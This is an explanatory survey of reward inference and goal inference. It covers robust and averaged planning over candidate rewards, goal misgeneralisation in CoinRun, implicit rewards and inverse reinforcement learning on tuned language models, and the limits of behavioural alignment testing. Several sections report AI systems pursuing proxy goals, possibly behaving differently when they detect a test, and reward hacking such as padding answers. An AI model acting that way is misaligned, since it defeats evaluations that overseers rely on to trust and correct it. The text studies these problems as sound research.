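Someone who has to act on an inferred reward needs a rule for choosing a plan when several candidates remain. Suppose ten rewards fit the data. Under nine of them, plan A is optimal and plan B loses 1. Under the tenth, plan B is optimal and plan A loses 8. Plan A has the smaller average loss, 0.8 against 0.9, but plan B has the smaller worst-case loss, 1 against 8. Most algorithms consider neither the average nor the worst case and plan with one of the candidate rewards.

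Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend minimising the worst-case loss over the candidate rewards. This requires no judgement about which candidates are more likely, and it guarantees that the actual loss cannot exceed the worst case if the true reward is among the candidates. They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task.

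The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value between the two policies across the candidate rewards and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the width of the range. With finite data, this bound increases by at most ε with high probability, and the data required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/ε. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies all the constraints with a positive margin.

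In their simulation, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm receives six pieces of information about her preferences. Across the candidates, the difference in value between two driving policies ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate is 0.2, and the true difference is 0.39. The estimate is guaranteed to be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 1.64. But the range includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no good robust solution. The only remedies are to collect more information or accept a weaker guarantee.

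In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same two researchers point out other weaknesses of worst-case planning. It can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise every policy could have an infinite loss. It is unclear how the choice of limit affects the result.

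This second paper averages over the candidate rewards instead. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. The average depends on how much weight each candidate gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit the agent's values and the advantages of its actions instead of the rewards. This gives all deterministic policies equal weight in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

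For a hard-optimal expert, the average reward is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in each state the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert, it is log π(a|s), up to scale. The compatible rewards for a soft-optimal expert differ only in the value function, and the set of value functions contains the negative of each member, so the shaping terms cancel in the average.

If the expert follows the assumed behavioural model, planning with this average in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward. The average is also easy to estimate. For a deterministic hard-optimal expert, the observer can compute it exactly after the demonstrations have covered every state the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert, if every estimated reward is within ε of its exact average, the best achievable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound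 is relative to the exact average, so it does not limit the loss under the true reward in a new environment.

Averaging does badly when a change alters what the actions do. The log-policy reward wrongly predicted that the robot would ignore a repaired door. This reward is also close to zero, its maximum, wherever the expert nearly always makes the same choice, so a planner may seek out such states even if the expert did not value them.

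Lazzati and Metelli tested their method in a grid world where the arrow actions were reversed, so "right" moved the agent left. In the original grid, the expert had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, the method largely repeated the expert's actions. This is sensible if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but if the expert wanted to reach a place on its right, repeating the actions moves the agent away from that place.

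## Inferring the goals of trained AI systems from their behaviour

A trained AI system's behaviour can leave its goal as unclear as that of the expert who moved right. Developers choose a reward, and training adjusts the system until its behaviour earns that reward in the training environments. If a different goal would produce the same behaviour there, the reward cannot favour the intended goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment.

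### Goals that fit the same training

In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as competently as before. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Amin and Singh call this experimental ambiguity, and observing the agent in further environments can remove it.

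The agent could also have been heading for the wall, because the coin had always stood next to one. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key even when keys were plentiful and half the keys were useless. In training, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would have behaved much like one that valued them as a means of opening chests.

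Later work showed that simple success rates can hide the problem. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it could be anywhere. But a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

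More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

The number of such levels needed depends on how thoroughly training optimises the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a true goal and a proxy goal that agree in most training levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the goals conflict in 1% of the levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each level where they conflict and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training can stop at any agent within 0.01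 of the best, it may produce this one. The paper's theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent comes within ε of the best result against this adversary, it will come within ε of the best return in any mixture of the same levels. The method requires developers to build levels where the goals conflict and to reward the agent correctly in them. In grid-world tests, existing versions of this method produced more robust agents than ordinary training did, but they did not always produce one within ε of the best result against the adversary.

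An observer can therefore ask which reward a system was trained on, which reward best predicts its behaviour, and whether it represents a goal of its own. The CoinRun agent was trained with a reward for reaching the coin, but a reward for going right best predicts its behaviour in new levels. We can't tell from either reward whether the network represents a goal of its own. The distinction is important for language models, where researchers have a formula for the training reward, which answers only the first question.

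### The reward implied by a tuned language model

Developers often tune a language model to earn a high reward without departing too far from a reference model, usually the same model before tuning. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for the reference model. For each prompt, tuning tries to maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

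Both sums run over all possible answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(x,y) and putting the result into the objective gives

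β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)).

The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The unique optimum is therefore π*. If the tuned model has reached it, then

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the first term the model's implicit reward and credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The observer cannot calculate it, because Z(x) depends on the unknown reward, and any other function of the prompt would fit equally well. The same ambiguity remained for the soft-optimal robot, where there was one free number per state. Here, each prompt is a state.

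Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, the tuned model gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. The implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.5/0.8) = −0.047 for A and 0.1 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.092 for B. The training reward for B was therefore 0.139 higher, although the tuned model gives both answers equally often. The rewards for A and B could have been 0 and 0.139, or 5 and 5.139.

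The calculation requires the observer to know β and the reference model, and to be right that tuning reached the optimum:

| Case | Inferred advantage of B |
|---|---|
| All assumptions correct | 0.139 |
| Observer believes β is 0.2 | 0.277 |
| Observer believes the reference model gave each answer half the time | 0 |
| Tuning stopped early, with A still at 65% | 0.077 |

As with a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observed behaviour cannot reveal such mistakes.

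The unknown term is harmless in some applications. Suppose developers use the recovered reward to tune a different model, which gives B only 5% of the time. With β still at 0.1, tuning should raise this to 17.4%, whichever of the compatible rewards they use. But the term matters if answers affect later prompts. If an assistant could steer a conversation towards either of two questions, its best choice would depend on which question offers the higher reward, and the formula does not determine this.

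Implicit rewards also tend to depend on the exact wording of an answer. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models and preference data. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the answer. The implicit models performed worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

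### Testing inverse reinforcement learning on language models

To test whether inverse reinforcement learning works on language models, researchers tune a model with a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's answers. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) that they had tuned to produce less toxic text. They trained a new reward model to score non-toxic text from the tuned model above toxic text from the original one. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

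They also tuned the original models again, using the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the training reward. The larger model's probability fell from 23.7% to 22.3% under the recovered reward and to 22.2% under the training reward.

The recovered rewards therefore had much the same effect as the training reward, but this doesn't show that the rewards themselves were the same. Joselowitz and colleagues had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so their method could learn to detect toxic text without learning much about the tuned model. The recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the training reward, so they weren't exact copies of it. A single run produced eight reward models that classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text and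 others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because developers can pick the reward that suits them, but that choice wouldn't show what the model had learned.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured how far the recovered rewards were from the known one. They collected 20,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the original model and one from the tuned model, and assumed that the tuned model's answer was the better one. Their method concentrates on "failures", pairs that the current estimate of the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These are their results for one type of inverse reinforcement learning, based on maximum entropy:

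| Method | Classification score (F1) | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| With failures found by the method itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| With failures found using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The distance ignores differences in scale and level, and runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. In Patel and colleagues' results, the version that finds its own failures classifies best, but the reward it recovers is further from the training reward than the one the standard method recovers. They nevertheless write that this version recovers the reward most faithfully.

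Patel and colleagues also prove that taking failures into account shrinks the set of candidate rewards. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. By chance, the tuned model will sometimes produce the more toxic answer of a pair. The training reward then ranks that answer lower, and a method that requires the opposite ranking will move away from the training reward. This may be why the method came closer to the training reward when it had toxicity labels. When they retuned a model, about 6% of its output was toxic with a failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with a standard one and 4% with the training reward.

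Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closest to recovering a training reward. They train a network to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set that also contains four from the original model. With unlimited data, the optimal score for an answer y to a prompt x is log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method therefore estimates the part of the reward that an observer can know under the formula, divided by β.

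Beigi and colleagues tested it on the language model Llama-2-7B, using five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on which answer was better in 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then tuned the original model again with each recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the first tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

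| Study | Training reward recovered? | Behaviour reproduced by new tuning? | Model's own goal found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Not shown | Similar toxicity | Not tested |
| Patel and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Not tested |
| Beigi and colleagues | Largely, apart from scale and the prompt term | Closely | Not tested |

The studies can compare the recovered reward only with the training reward, so none of them tests whether it is the model's own goal. For the CoinRun agent, a method that inferred "get the coin" from behaviour in training would have matched the training reward perfectly but failed to predict the agent's behaviour once the coin moved. Tuning the original model again does not rule out this kind of mistake, since the new model may misgeneralise in the same way. The models also have at most about eight billion parameters, and the recovered rewards score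 single answers instead of long tasks.

### Roles assigned by prompt

One way to know an agent's goal in advance is to assign it. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) prompted Llama 3.1-8B to play characters in a grid world full of moral choices. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good or Chaotic Evil. These outlooks, which the paper calls "belief systems", are values rather than beliefs about how the world works. Starace and Soule then used neural networks to try to identify each character's motivation and outlook from more than a million steps of recorded behaviour.

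The networks identified a character's motivation with 98% to 100% accuracy. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, identified the moral outlook only 24% of the time, and a transformer reached 34%, compared with 11% for guessing. The transformer recognised 59% of Chaotic Evil characters but only 23% of Lawful Neutral ones. Characters who seek wealth reliably go after resources, whereas characters with different moral outlooks may all help a stranger, whether out of kindness, duty or a wish to keep the world in balance.

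These low figures show that some values are hard to infer even in favourable conditions. Starace and Soule knew all the candidates, had labelled examples of each, and kept only episodes in which the agent's choices fitted its role well. The figures do not prove that the outlooks are observationally equivalent, because the transformer detected differences that the recurrent networks had missed, and a better method might detect more.

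An observer has no such list or labels for a goal acquired in training. A model playing an assigned role is acting out a description, and it may pursue a goal of its own differently. Its training can also interfere with the role. Llama often chose protective actions when playing an evil character, which Starace and Soule attribute to its safety training.

The networks also transferred poorly. When three other language models played the same roles, accuracy fell to around 60% for motivations and to between 11% and 22% for moral outlooks. The networks had apparently learned how Llama 3.1-8B expresses each role, and only some of this applied to other models.

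### What finite tests leave open

Developers also use behaviour to judge whether a system is aligned, meaning that it follows their intended standards in every situation and not only in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that passing a finite set of tests cannot establish this. The argument has three premises:

- The tests cover only a finite set of interactions.
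- The system may respond to cues that are more common in tests than in ordinary use, whether or not it recognises them as signs of a test.
- At least two explanations of the system predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

These two explanations are observationally equivalent under the tests, so repeating the tests does not help.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. The CoinRun agent satisfies it without any cue that it is being tested, because the two goals lead to the same behaviour on every level with the coin at the end. With such cues, a system can also behave differently in situations that would otherwise be the same in tests and in use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about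 whether it is being tested or used. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This bound helps only when ordinary use closely resembles the tests, because a situation that never occurs in the tests reveals that the system is in use.

The argument shows that a system could behave well only under test, but not how often training produces such a system. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise show only that planners that ignore their goals are possible. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can expose failures and show how reliably a system behaves in the situations they cover. Bellot and colleagues' bounds allow some predictions outside those situations, but only for an agent whose goal is known. If the goal is unknown, the observer needs observations from new situations, evidence about the goals that training tends to produce, or information from inside the system.

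### Varied environments, varied goals and internal evidence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how much new situations can reveal about an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never seen, and its training did not determine which object in a pair it should choose.

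The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. As in the softmax rule, the difference between two objects' scores determined how often the agent should choose one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. However, the scores may reflect which objects the network detects easily as well as which it pursues.

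Training history also mattered, as agents trained on a second goal still favoured features of their first. If the two goals shared a colour, for example, the agents learned to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young use such patterns to predict an agent's choices from its training alone. Such evidence can favour one explanation over another that fits the same behaviour, but it may not apply to other systems. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, while an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

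A credible method for inferring a system's goals should detect when researchers change those goals. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models what a speaker would say to someone whose cake, for example, deserved one star out of five. The options included indirect remarks such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the answers with a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and how they come across. When a prompt told the language models to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the inferred weights shifted in the expected direction.

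The accuracy of the weights depends on the model of speech, which researchers designed for people. A goal set by a prompt raises the same doubt as an assigned role. But Murthy and colleagues also followed eight open models through preference tuning, where no prompt set the goal. The weights changed most in the first quarter of tuning. The original model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the tuning method did, so early training may leave lasting effects in language models too.

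Internal evidence can reveal things that behaviour does not. For example, P-learning infers a world model from an agent's Q-values. The probabilities a language model assigns to answers it never gives can also be informative. Razin and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle whose solution is a round trip through a network of points, visiting each point once. The model never produced a correct route, but its implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases. An observer who saw only its answers would have concluded that it had learned nothing about the puzzle.

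Interpreting a system's internals requires knowing what its parts represent. Beigi and colleagues break their recovered reward into features and look for those linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in unintended ways, such as by padding its answers. They need about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking to identify these features. The features also come from the network they trained to imitate the reward, so they are not direct evidence of what happens inside the language model. If two systems had identical test results but differed in an internal feature, that feature would distinguish them. But Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem how to establish whether such a feature reflects robust alignment or a superficial rule.

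Internal evidence can also point to a different goal from the one that behaviour suggests. The CoinRun agent included a critic, a component that learned during training to estimate the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and that a coin's presence made no discernible difference. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the permeable wall, but it ran through.
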